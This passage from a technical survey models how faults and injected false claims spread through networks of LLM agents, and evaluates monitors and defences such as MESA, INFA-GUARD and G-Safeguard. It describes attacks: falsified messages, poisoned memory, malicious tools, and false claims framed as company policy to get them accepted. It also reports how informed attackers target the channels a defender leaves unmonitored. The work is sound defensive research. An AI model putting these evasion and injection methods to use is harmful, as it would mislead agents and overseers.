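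The company can avoid this by having W put the package name and the safe version in fixed fields, which ordinary software copies unchanged while agents rewrite the text around them. If W also signed the fields, C could discard any altered copy, and f + 1 separate paths would be enough because C would need only one intact copy. The signature would need a date, since a faulty relay could otherwise resend last month's advice, and even a dated signature would not ensure that W's claim is true.

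LeBlanc and colleagues' rule is even harder to apply to text because it needs values that a node can sort and average. Severity ratings work, but version numbers don't. Averaging versions 4.2 and 5.0 gives a version that nobody recommended and that may not exist.

Signers can meet the condition that nobody shares a credential and still share a weakness. If V and V₂ run the same model with similar instructions, the same misleading repair could fool both. Dolev's results allow for any f nodes to fail together, whatever the reason, so the theorem still holds, but f is larger than the company assumed. The 2.8% in the table also depends on the signers failing independently. If all three always failed together, the chance of a false approval would be 10%, the same as with one signer. A later section covers the evidence on how often models make the same mistakes.

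Using different models for V and V₂ should help, but both would still read C's repair, as nearly any useful signer must. It therefore also matters what each signer checks. If V₂ were an ordinary program that signed only after the repair had passed tests that no agent could edit, C could not persuade it to sign. If H looked up the flaw on the library maintainer's own website instead of relying on W's notes, a false note in M would no longer be enough to mislead H about the safe version. The company could then require signatures from both V₂ and H, instead of any two of the three, so that V's approval could never replace either check.

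## How likely spread is, and when it sustains itself

Reachable sets and cuts treat every influence edge alike, whether it passes on nearly every fault or hardly any. If the company assigns each edge a probability of passing on a fault, it can estimate how likely a false warning is to reach customers or production.

### The chance of reaching a sink

The usual starting point is the *independent cascade* model. When a fault reaches a node, it gets one chance to cross each outgoing edge, independently of the others. Požar and Krész (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model*, describe an equivalent procedure that randomly draws which edges are *live* before the fault starts. The fault then reaches exactly the nodes that the source can reach along live edges, so each draw needs only an ordinary graph search.

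Suppose every edge is live with probability 0.5. In the message-only graph, the only path from W to Y is W→P→A→Y. All three edges must be live, which happens with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. Adding the memory M gives W a second two-edge route to A. Each route is live with probability 0.25, so at least one is live with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. The edge A→Y must also be live, so the probability of spread from W to Y is 0.4375 × 0.5 ≈ 0.219.

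The chance of reaching X is harder to calculate because the routes to C overlap. The path W→P→A→M→C shares the edge W→P with W→P→C and the edge M→C with W→M→C. One solution is to treat each combination of W's two outgoing edges separately.

| Live edges leaving W | Chance of this case | Chance that the fault then reaches C |
|---|---|---|
| both | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| only W→P | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| only W→M | 0.25 | 0.5 |
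| neither | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second row, P→C is live half the time. When it isn't, the fault can still reach C through P→A→M→C with probability 0.125, so the total probability of reaching C is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125. Averaging the four rows gives 0.453 for C, and the three remaining edges reduce the probability of reaching X to 0.057.

With the earlier harm weights of 10 for X and 4 for Y, the expected harm is 10 × 0.057 + 4 × 0.219 ≈ 1.44, compared with an H_sum of 14. Email now contributes more than production because Y is closer to W. The average number of affected nodes would not show this. Požar and Krész point out that this average can be the same whether many nodes face a moderate risk or a few face almost all of it. W affects 2.6 other nodes on average, but the company can't tell from that average how often X is among them.

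With probabilities, we can also measure the benefit of checks that sometimes fail, which the cut analysis left out because these checks leave the path open. If the reviewer V catches 95% of bad repairs, the edge V→D passes a fault with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the chance that a fault spreads from W to X falls from 0.057 to 0.0057.

These probabilities only make sense for a stated period. Suppose each message or memory lookup has an independent 50% chance of passing on the fault, and every edge carries five of them after the fault arrives. Each edge then passes the fault with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97, and the fault spreads from W to Y about 97% of the time. An attacker who can submit 20 bad repairs has a 64% chance of getting at least one past a reviewer that catches 95% of them, if the attempts are independent. A low probability per message therefore gives little protection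 to agents that run for months.

### When edges pass faults together

The figures above depend heavily on the edges being independent. Suppose instead that one coin toss decides every edge, so either all the edges are live or none are. Each edge is still live with probability 0.5, but W now reaches each sink with probability 0.5. M no longer makes a difference, because the second route is live only when the first one is.

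| | Message-only graph, independent edges | Graph with M, independent edges | Either graph, one shared coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| W reaches Y | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.5 |
| W reaches X | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm | 0.81 | 1.44 | 7 |

If all the agents ran on the same model, a false claim might fool all of them or none, which would be close to the shared coin case. A later section covers the causes of such linked failures.

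*Stochastic Bounds on Distributions of Optimal Value Functions* (Weiss, 1985) studies what can be concluded from each component's own probability of passing without knowing how the components fail together. When all the links in a chain share one random draw, the chance that every link passes is the highest possible and equals the lowest of their individual probabilities. Sharing a draw among parallel alternatives gives the lowest possible chance that at least one passes. Linked failures can therefore make long chains more dangerous than independence suggests, while making extra routes matter less. Two required approvals also form a chain, so two signers who always make the same mistakes are no safer than one.

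If the company knows only that each edge has probability 0.5, it can conclude only that W's chance of reaching Y is between 0 and 0.5, depending on how failures are linked. The chance can't exceed 0.5 because the edge A→Y is live only half the time. It would be 0 if W's two outgoing edges were live only when A→Y was not.

*Polynomial-time algorithms for Multimarginal Optimal Transport problems with structure* (2020) gives an example of an ordinary communication network in which each link has a fixed probability of working, but the chance that the whole network stays connected ranges from 40% to 90% depending on how failures coincide. If links fail independently, it is about 60%. Known algorithms can quickly compute the lowest and highest chances for networks of this kind, but there is no known fast way to compute the independent figure exactly. Weiss likewise finds that his limits are generally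 much easier to calculate than the probability under one particular pattern of failures. A company that doubts its failures are independent may therefore find the worst case easier to compute than the figure that assumes independence.

### Why exact probabilities are hard to compute

Each of the example's eleven edges is either live or not, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. If every edge is live with probability 0.5, all the combinations are equally likely, and W reaches Y in 448 of them and X in 116. A network with 100 edges has about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to list. Splitting the problem into cases works for a small graph, but large networks can have too many overlapping routes for that.

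*Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, 2026) summarises earlier results showing that computing the exact probability that one node reaches another is *#P-complete*, even if every edge has probability 0.5, and also if the graph has no cycles. #P is a class of counting problems, such as how many combinations of live edges include a path from W to X. A fast exact method for any #P-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Checking whether a path exists at all is much easier, because it takes a single search.

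The company can instead estimate the probability by simulation, drawing the live edges at random many times and recording how often W reaches the sink. With r runs, the standard error is at most 1/(2√r), whatever the size of the network. With 10,000 runs that is 0.005, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

That precision is enough for Y, but plain simulation works badly for very rare events. If the true chance of reaching a payment tool is one in a million, there is about a 99% chance that none of 10,000 runs will reach it. The company could mistake that result for proof that the payment tool is safe, even though a graph search would immediately find the open path.

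Feng and colleagues found a method that estimates the probability of a fault reaching a sink to within a chosen fraction ε of its true value, even when that probability is tiny. Its running time grows roughly as nm/ε² for a graph with n nodes and m edges. The method estimates the probability of reaching each node, in roughly decreasing order of probability, and saves the state of searches that have reached it. Later searches restart from those saved states, so the method doesn't rely on rare runs that travel all the way from the source. The chance that a fault does *not* reach a sink is probably hard even to approximate to within a chosen fraction of its true value. That matters if faults nearly always get through and the company wants to know whether a control has doubled a very small chance of containment.

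A company comparing hundreds of possible controls might not want to run a large simulation for each one. Požar and Krész compared formulas that approximate the probabilities without sampling. A method they developed, which corrects for some interactions between routes, had the lowest median error on every network they tried. These formulas still assume independent edges and need the edge probabilities as inputs. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits the rates of a related cascade model to recorded agent runs. The next section covers how well such models predict damage.

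### Faults that reproduce

A fault can sustain itself in a large fleet of agents. The number of compromised agents tends to grow if each one compromises, on average, more than one other before operators remove it, and the spread tends to die out if that average is below one. A single average isn't enough to predict this when different kinds of agents spread faults at different rates.

A *reproduction matrix* keeps those rates separate. Each entry is the expected number of agents in one class that a compromised agent in another class will newly compromise before operators remove it. Matsuoka gives an example with networked agents, which can write messages and shared data, and more isolated agents, which read some of what the networked ones write.

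| One compromised agent of this class | New compromised networked agents | New compromised isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | a = 0.75 | b = 0.40 |
| Isolated | c = 0.55 | d = 0.45 |

Faults can spread in growing numbers across two classes of agents even when they would be expected to die out within either class alone. A compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents, and a compromised isolated agent compromises an average of 0.45 other isolated ones. But faults also travel between the classes in both directions. Starting from one compromised networked agent, the expected number of newly compromised agents is 1.15 in the first generation, 1.26 in the second and 1.38 in the third.

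The long-run growth factor is the matrix's *spectral radius*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is a number λ for which some mix of the two classes keeps the same proportions from one generation to the next while its total is multiplied by λ. For a two-by-two matrix, the eigenvalues solve

(λ − a)(λ − d) − bc = 0

With these numbers, the equation becomes λ² − 1.20λ + 0.1175 = 0. The larger solution is (1.20 + √0.97)/2 = 1.092, so the expected number grows by about 9% per generation and doubles in about eight generations. *Local Reproduction Numbers for Analysis and Optimal Mitigation of Epidemic Processes* (2026) uses the spectral radius in the same way for epidemics and gives each node its own reproduction number.

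Matsuoka also gives a quick test that doesn't require solving the equation. If a and d are both below 1, the spectral radius exceeds 1 exactly when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

To derive this test, let f(λ) be the left side of the eigenvalue equation. Its graph is an upward-opening parabola with its lowest point at (a + d)/2, which is below 1. The curve rises to the right of that point, so the larger solution is above 1 exactly when f(1) is negative. Since f(1) = (1 − a)(1 − d) − bc, this happens exactly when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

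Following the fault around the loop gives the same result. One compromised networked agent leads to 1/(1 − a) = 4 compromised networked agents, including itself, through spread within its class. These compromise 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, which become 1.6/(1 − 0.45) = 2.91 after spread within the isolated class. Those compromise 2.91 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the fault by 1.6, which equals bc/((1 − a)(1 − d)) = 0.220/0.1375.

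The test can also show how much isolation is enough. Reducing b from 0.40 to below 0.25 brings the spectral radius below 1, even with the other entries, including spread within each class, unchanged. Matsuoka's own example of better controls reduces all four entries, to a = 0.35, b = 0.08, c = 0.10 and d = 0.12, which gives a spectral radius of 0.381.

Even then, one compromised networked agent compromises another 0.7 agents on average before the spread dies out. A spectral radius below 1 doesn't prevent harm if one of those agents can make payments.

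All of these inputs are invented. Matsuoka calls them synthetic and says that they are not field estimates, so the 1.092 describes no real fleet. To get real values, researchers would have to measure five quantities for each pair of classes:

- how often an agent of one class contacts agents of the other
- how long a compromised agent stays active
- how often the message gets through
- how often it succeeds in changing the recipient
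- how often the change persists

Each entry of the matrix is the product of the five factors. For example, four contacts a day for two days, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 for the last three steps, would give 4 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. If operators removed compromised networked agents twice as fast, both a and b would halve, and the spectral radius would fall from 1.092 to about 0.75.

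The threshold also applies only if compromised agents of one class act independently and plenty of unaffected agents remain. Real fleets often violate these conditions. Matsuoka notes that fleets have limited numbers of agents and often share models and credentials, and that defenders change their behaviour during an attack. The matrix doesn't count a bad software release that reaches every agent at once, because no compromised agent passed it on.

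Spectral radii from different papers may not be comparable. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which studies how preferences spread among agents that evaluate work, sets each agent's influence on itself to 1, so in the fully connected networks it considers, any positive influence between agents puts the spectral radius above 1. Two agents that influence each other with strength 0.01 would have a spectral radius of 1.01, even if that influence were harmless. The paper acknowledges that subtracting each agent's self-influence would give a more conventional threshold.

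### Pipelines with a spectral radius of zero

The spectral radius can be zero even in a network where a fault reaches every sink. The message-only version of the company's network has no cycles, and a fault can take at most five steps through it. The sixth power of its matrix is therefore all zeros, so every eigenvalue is zero. This remains true when every edge passes the fault with certainty, in which case W reaches both X and Y every time.

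*Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026) proves that, if every edge has weight 1, the spectral radius is 0 for a graph without cycles, 1 if the cycles don't overlap and more than 1 if they do. The full example has one cycle, A→M→A, so its spectral radius is 1. If A also replied to P, there would be a second cycle through A, and the spectral radius would rise to √2 (about 1.41). W's reachable set would stay the same, since W could already reach every other node.

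*An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the usual threshold for a disease with the same rates everywhere. Infection persists if the ratio of the spreading rate to the recovery rate exceeds 1 divided by the graph's spectral radius. The required ratio grows without limit as the spectral radius approaches zero. A pipeline has a spectral radius of zero, so no spreading rate is high enough to keep an infection going in one.

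The spectral radius is more useful for judging whether a fault will keep returning after operators clean individual agents than for judging how far it will spread in one pass. The company also cares about a fault that passes through only once, because one pass is enough to trigger an irreversible action such as sending an email. *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) observes that in a strongly directional network, a spreading process may reach most of the system and then disappear. With feedback, a process may sustain itself indefinitely even if it reaches only part of the system.

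### Accuracy against contagion

Extra connections can spread faults, but agents also use them to correct one another. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, ask when a network can have enough connections for accuracy but too few for false claims to keep spreading.

The model follows one false claim. At any moment, an agent may be unaware of the claim, have received it without repeating it, be repeating it as true, or have rejected it and still hold the correction. An agent can reject the claim before repeating it, correct itself after repeating it, or check the claim before anyone sends it. An agent that loses its correction becomes vulnerable again. Researchers can assign these states from the messages agents send, without guessing what the agents believe.

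In the full version, every agent and every edge has its own rates, and the reproduction number R is the spectral radius of the resulting matrix. When all the rates are equal, it simplifies to

R = q × τ × ρ(A)

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the communication graph, τ measures how much exposure one spreading agent delivers along one edge before the agent is corrected, and q measures how readily the others adopt the claim. The value of q depends on the share of agents that hold no correction and the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim before rejecting it. If agents check the claim in advance at the same rate as they lose corrections, half of them hold the correction in the long run, and q is half what it would be without advance checking.

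In the model, a newly introduced claim dies out when R is below 1 and spreads when R is above 1. This result is exact for equations that treat neighbouring agents' states as independent. A real group of agents is finite, so chance can end a claim's spread when R is above 1 or prolong it when R is below 1.

Niu and colleagues measure accuracy with a simple vote. Each agent has one opinion of its own and receives one from each of its d neighbours. The opinions are independent, and each is right with the same probability p > 0.5. The agent follows the majority and breaks ties at random. Let k be the smallest number of neighbours that gives the required accuracy.

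With p = 0.65 and a required accuracy of 90%, k is 16, so each decision needs 17 opinions. Opinions beyond the first help only in pairs, because going from an odd number to the next even number makes ties possible and leaves the accuracy unchanged.

Their main theorem is that R ≥ qτk in any connected network that has only two-way links and meets the accuracy target. The proof uses the fact that a graph's spectral radius is at least its average number of neighbours, which is at least k if every agent has at least k neighbours.

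So if qτk is 1 or more, no network of this kind can meet the accuracy target and keep R below 1. If qτk is below 1, a connected network in which every agent has exactly k neighbours does both, provided one exists. No other network of this kind that meets the target has a lower R.

In Niu and colleagues' example with 32 agents and τ = 0.12, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours for accuracy and can have at most 31.

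| Readiness to adopt, q | R with 16 neighbours each | R with 31 neighbours each | Accurate networks with R below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | all accurate networks |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | only those with ρ(A) below 25 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | none |

In the middle row, a network in which every agent has the same number of neighbours will work if that number is from 16 to 24. In the last row, rearranging the links cannot help, so the company would have to make agents less likely to adopt false claims, correct them sooner or accept lower accuracy.

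Whether more links increase contagion depends on how agents divide their communication. If an agent posts one message that every neighbour reads in full, each new neighbour adds exposure. Niu and colleagues prove that if each agent instead divides a fixed total amount of communication, b, equally among its recipients, R equals qb whatever the graph's shape or number of links, as long as every agent sends to at least one other. An agent with twice as many recipients gives each one half as much exposure, so the total stays the same. Comparing a sparse network with a dense one therefore requires knowing whether agents send more in total when they have more recipients.

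The company's pipeline doesn't meet the condition on sending, because D acts on production and sends nothing to other agents. The accuracy theorem also fits it poorly, because P, C and V do different jobs, so C can't take a majority vote of their opinions. The theory applies better to a group of similar agents that discuss the same question.

### Simulated outbreaks and a six-agent test

Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulations of their model with 32 agents. They varied the number of neighbours from 8 to 30 and tried both ways of dividing exposure, with 500 runs for each combination. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents repeated the claim.

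| Exposure | q | Neighbours | R | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on every edge | 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| Same on every edge | 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| Same on every edge | 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| Same on every edge | 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |
| Fixed total per sender | 2/3 | 8 to 30 | 1.20 | 15.8% to 28.2% |

The risk rises gradually with R, with no sudden jump at 1. Even at R = 1.28, nearly three quarters of runs had no outbreak. Some runs with R below 1 had one, so a company that tolerates few outbreaks would want R well below 1. The last row shows that networks with the same R can have quite different outbreak risks. The simulations follow the model's rules, so they test how well R summarises the model's behaviour but can't show whether language models behave that way.

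The researchers also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. They gave one agent a false claim to spread and compared networks in which each agent had two, four or five neighbours. Every other agent had its own correct source, whose stated reliability ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 across the six positions. The false claim always had a stated reliability of 0.80. The researchers measured the first step of the spread on all 36 questions, but followed the spread to its end on only 12.

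| Neighbours per agent | Average number of neighbours that adopted the claim at the first step | Average share of the other five agents that ever adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% |

With more links, the claim spread to more neighbours at the first step, but the share of exposed neighbours that adopted it stayed at one third. Going from four neighbours to five did not change the final spread in any of the 12 full runs.

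The experiment's design largely determined these numbers. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever source had the higher stated reliability and answered that it was unsure when they tied. Only two of the six private sources, at 0.74 and 0.78, were less reliable than the false report. The researchers rotated the sources evenly among the agents, so on average a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim. Multiplying one third by two, four and five neighbours gives the first-step results exactly. When each agent had four neighbours, the claim already reached every agent that would accept it, so a fifth link could not add any more.

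Niu and colleagues say the experiment tests instruction-following and doesn't estimate how readily hallucinations spread. They used only one model. Adding links also shortened the paths between agents, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more links from the effect of shorter paths. It also doesn't test the theory's claims about accuracy. Those claims assume that the agents voting form their opinions independently. If the agents share the same mistaken belief, 17 opinions may be no more accurate than one.

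## How well network structure predicts the damage in experiments

Reachable sets, cuts and growth rates are all ways to predict from a network's shape where faults will do harm. Researchers have tested this on working agents by planting a false message or a faulty agent at different points in the network and counting how often the final result is wrong. If position predicts damage, a company that can't check every channel can use the network's shape to choose which ones to check.

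### Comparing whole networks

Early experiments compared networks of different shapes. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made agents faulty by rewriting their role descriptions or by inserting errors into their messages. Accuracy fell by 23.7 points in linear networks, 10.5 in flat ones and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical networks to a higher-level agent that can compare several answers to the same subtask. The company's planner P also directs other agents, but A and C do different jobs, so P could not compare their answers in this way even if they reported back.

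Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*, found that star networks, in which every agent communicates through one hub, were more vulnerable to attack. Their own measures of network structure tracked the observed safety better than traditional graph measures did.

A hierarchy and a star both have a central agent, so these results seem to conflict. Where the fault starts may explain much of the difference, because a central agent can filter out its workers' errors but sends its own errors to everyone. *From Spark to Fire* describes a test of two star-shaped systems, built with the agent frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI. In both, an error planted in the supervisor spread to every agent. When the error started in a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% with LangGraph and 15.9% with CrewAI.

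The paper calls the LangGraph supervisor a "strict informational cut-set", which overstates the result. The supervisor is a language model that dropped most of the errors it received. Messages can still pass through it, and a differently worded error might get past.

### Comparing channels within a network

The company can't tell from whole-network averages which of its channels to check. *MESA* covers eight networks of five to seven agents, six with common shapes and two random. The agents handled customer-service cases, wrote short programs or debated quiz questions, using five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In each test, a model intercepted the messages on one channel and replaced them with plausible but false information. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct result into a wrong one.

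In customer service, the most damaging 20% of channels produced 59% of the successful attacks. The average success rate there ranged from about 35% in the chain to 10% in the mesh, where every agent messages every other agent. In the debates, the average reached only about 7%.

The tasks differ in how they divide information among the agents. In customer service, one agent sees the order records, another sees the returns policy, and a supervisor relies on both. If someone falsifies the first agent's report, the supervisor may have nothing to check it against. The programming agents all receive the same specification, and the debaters all receive the same question, so they can often spot a false message.

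Part of the mesh's advantage comes from the fault affecting a smaller share of the sender's messages. Falsifying one channel in a chain corrupts everything the sender passes on. In a five-agent mesh, each agent has four outgoing channels, so three recipients still get the true message. The 10% figure therefore doesn't show how well a mesh contains a compromised agent, which could lie to all four recipients.

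### What the graph predicts without test runs

MESA ranks channels before any attack occurs. Its score starts with six features of the graph:

- the number of shortest paths that use the channel
- whether there is a short alternative route
- whether there is any alternative route at all
- the number of connections at the busier end of the channel
- the number of channels leaving the sender
- the number of channels entering the receiver

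The last three features lower a channel's estimated importance, on the theory that well-connected agents have other information to compare. Each feature ranks the channels, and the score is the unweighted average of those rankings.

MESA covers only messages between agents, so applying it to the company's network means leaving out the memory M and the tools. Three features then have the same value for every channel, because there are no alternative routes and each receiver has a single incoming channel. The other three give this order:

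| Rank | Channel | Pairs of agents whose shortest path uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C→V | 6 |
| 2 | V→D | 4 |
| 3 | W→P | 5 |
| 4 | P→C | 6 |
| 5 | P→A | 2 |

P→A comes last because it leads to only one agent, though that agent can send emails that nobody can recall. None of the six features accounts for harm at the sinks. The researchers tried adding the distance from each channel to the nearest decision or action, but coverage of successful attacks fell by 4.4 percentage points, so they left it out. Their customer-service task ends in a single decision, so the result may not hold for a network with several very different sinks.

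The graph features alone did little better than chance. The researchers added two probes that use ordinary tasks and no attacks. One removes a channel and measures how much accuracy falls. The other keeps the channel but replaces its messages with uninformative filler. For example, the company could blank out P's instructions to C and see how often C still writes the right repair.

| How the channels were chosen | Successful attacks covered by 10% of channels | By 20% of channels |
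|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| Graph features only | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| Graph features and probes | 33.9% | 42.9% |

An attack is covered if it entered through a selected channel, whether or not a detector would have caught it. Random selection covers more than 10% because MESA rounds up to a whole channel, and one channel is a quarter of a four-channel chain. Choosing the best 10% of channels with perfect knowledge of the attack results would cover 39.6%. The full score closed about three quarters of the gap between random selection and perfect knowledge, while the graph features alone closed about 6%.

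The probes seem to help because they measure whether the agents depend on a channel. A channel can lie on many paths yet carry information that the receiver already has. The probes can also miss channels, because MESA scores only those whose messages agents used. An error-report channel that carries no messages during the ordinary tasks would get no score.

The ranking results come from customer service, with three models and five network shapes. In programming, the full score beat random selection by only 1.2 percentage points. On the two random graphs, its correlation with actual damage averaged 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement, and was statistically distinguishable from zero for only one of the five models. The method did transfer to different software when the researchers rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, with correlations of 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for another,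 excluding the mesh, where almost no attack succeeded.

### Placing a detector, and attackers who know where it is

A ranking is useful only if checking the selected channels stops attacks. In the experiments, a detector compared each message with the receiver's other evidence and replaced unsupported messages with a neutral placeholder.

| Channels monitored | Attacks prevented | Accuracy when nothing is attacked |
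|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, chosen by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Monitoring a fifth of the channels was almost as effective as monitoring them all, and it blocked fewer good messages. But the estimates are rough. They come from ten combinations of model and network, and the 95% confidence intervals for MESA (21.0% to 44.2%) and random placement (0.1% to 29.4%) overlap. Even when the detector covered every channel, two thirds of attacks got through, so better placement could not have stopped them.

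An attacker can also use the ranking. Corrupting the two highest-ranked channels succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random channels. In a test of defences against informed attackers, the defender could protect two channels and the attacker could corrupt three, in chain, ring and hub networks.

| Defender's choice of two channels | Success of an attacker who knows the ranking | Success of an attacker who exploits the defender's method |
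|---|---|---|
| Always the top two | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Two at random from the top four | 12.8% | 47.8% |
| Two at random from all channels | 14.7% | 55.0% |

An attacker who knows only the ranking wastes effort on protected channels, but one who knows that the defender always protects the top two attacks the next three instead. When the defender chose the protected channels at random before each run, the attacker could not know exactly which ones were protected, but nearly half of the attacks still succeeded.

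MESA measures how much harm a false message would do on a channel, without considering how easily an attacker could put one there. Channels from internal agents such as the supervisor were often the most damaging, with an attack success rate of about 70% in the ring. Channels that outsiders could influence more easily had rates of 5% to 18%. When attackers could use only the channels they could realistically reach, protecting the top-ranked ones cut the success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub network but made no difference in the ring, the mesh or a hybrid network. A company worried mainly about hostile web pages would therefore want to rank the channels near W separately.

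### Fitting a model of spread

*From Spark to Fire* tests whether a version of the independent cascade model can reproduce the course of an outbreak. In each round, an agent that has adopted an error passes it along each outgoing channel with probability β and drops it with probability δ.

The researchers first gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and followed it for five rounds, with 20 runs for each network. They then fitted β and δ to the average share of agents repeating the codeword. The table also lists each network's spectral radius, which depends only on the network's shape.

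| Network | β | δ | Spectral radius | Final share of agents with the codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The model's typical error was about 3 to 4 percentage points in these networks. The researchers fitted two parameters to only four points on each curve and didn't try to predict new runs, so the small error is only limited evidence that the model can predict damage. The fitted model also starts every agent at the same level of infection, so it can't show whether the fault's starting point matters.

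The fitted β varies too much between networks to be a fixed property of the agents. If the company used a β measured in a chain to predict spread in a mesh, it could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

The paper treats β × spectral radius > δ as a warning sign of an outbreak. For the chain, the left side is zero, so the rule predicts that the codeword will fade, yet it reached 92% of the agents. This is possible because a message can pass once along a chain without self-sustaining growth. The researchers call their indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

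The model fitted real attacks less closely, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points. In two systems with the same star shape, attacks succeeded 42% of the time with CrewAI (β = 0.22) and nearly 100% of the time with LangGraph (β = 0.47). The researchers suspect that the frameworks route and reuse messages differently, which the star shape doesn't show.

### The same graph with different messages

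To imitate an ordinary error, the researchers put an outdated notice about moving a data source into the first agent's instructions in six frameworks with three or four agents each. In five frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the error, and in the sixth, an average of 89.2% did. The error moved through chains one step at a time, reached all the workers in a star as soon as the supervisor adopted it, and spread through meshes in at most three steps. The shape of the network affected how fast the error spread more than how many agents finally adopted it, though networks this small leave little room for differences.

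With the graph and entry point unchanged, the wording of a false claim greatly affected how often it caused a wrong final result. A claim inserted as an ordinary message rarely did so, except in one combination of framework and task, where it succeeded 46.7% of the time. When the message presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as already verified, the success rate rose to between 85% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was 31.7% to 51.7%. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, changing a message's route made little difference when its wording stayed fixed.

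The researchers then built a defence that works on the content of messages and leaves the network alone. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims that it has already confirmed. Claims that contradict the record go back to the sender for correction. The defence has three settings for claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts:

- *Speed* passes them on with a warning.
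- *Balanced* verifies those from important agents, such as ones that summarise or make decisions.
- *Strict* verifies them all.

On average, the final result was free of the attacker's claim in 89% of runs with Speed, 93% with Balanced and 94% with Strict, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. But with LangGraph and claims presented as company policy, Speed protected only 58.3% of runs.

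Balanced raised that figure to 85.8%, about the same as Strict, so verifying the hub's claims gave nearly all the benefit. Balanced saved no work, though, because almost everything in a star passes through the hub. In the chain and the mesh, it used less than half as much text per successful run as Strict. But protection against the same attack fell from 95.0% to 88.3% in the chain and from 100% to 95.0% in the mesh.

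Detecting false claims without blocking them barely helped. With Strict's blocking step removed, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the attacker's claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. The blocking happens outside the agents, as a gate requires, but the defence is not a cut because language models still judge many of the claims. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

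### Choosing which agents to isolate or repair

Other defences use the graph during a run to identify agents that have gone wrong. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a *graph neural network*, a model that judges each node partly by what its neighbours send, to look for unusual patterns in the agents' conversation. The defence then cuts the connections of suspicious agents.

Zhou and colleagues extend this approach in INFA-GUARD, which distinguishes attackers from the agents they have infected. Its detector estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected, based on the agent's latest reply, the change since its previous reply and the average of all its replies so far.

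Zhou and colleagues also use the graph to correct the detector. An infected agent must have received the false information from a neighbour, so at least one of its neighbours must be an attacker or also infected. If the detector flags an agent with no flagged neighbours, the system either dismisses the flag as a false alarm or treats the agent's most suspicious neighbour as the source.

This reasoning fails if the graph omits a channel. Suppose W's false note infects the analyst A through M, while P stays uninfected. Zhou and colleagues' graph has no separate node for M, so P is the only neighbour in the graph that could have infected A. The system wrongly identifies P as the source of A's infection if the detector has already identified W, and wrongly treats A as uninfected if the detector has missed W and A's infection score isn't rising.

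INFA-GUARD uses a language model to rewrite the replies of infected agents. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. This makes sense when similar agents are answering the same question. In the company's network, replacing W with a copy of the reviewer V would leave no agent to read the web.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two defences in random networks. The table gives the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds.

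| Attack | Model | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about quiz questions | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading claims about quiz questions | Qwen3-235B | 79.3% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Malicious tools | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Malicious tools | Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Poisoned memory | GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
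| Poisoned memory | Qwen3-235B | 44.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Both defences helped in every case. INFA-GUARD also worked in larger groups without retraining, reducing the share from 20.9% to 9.1% with 20 agents and from 17.3% to 9.2% with 50. But INFA-GUARD wasn't always the most effective defence. AgentSafe, which restricts what data agents can exchange, reduced the share to 0.3% for malicious tools with Qwen3-235B, but barely helped against misleading quiz claims.

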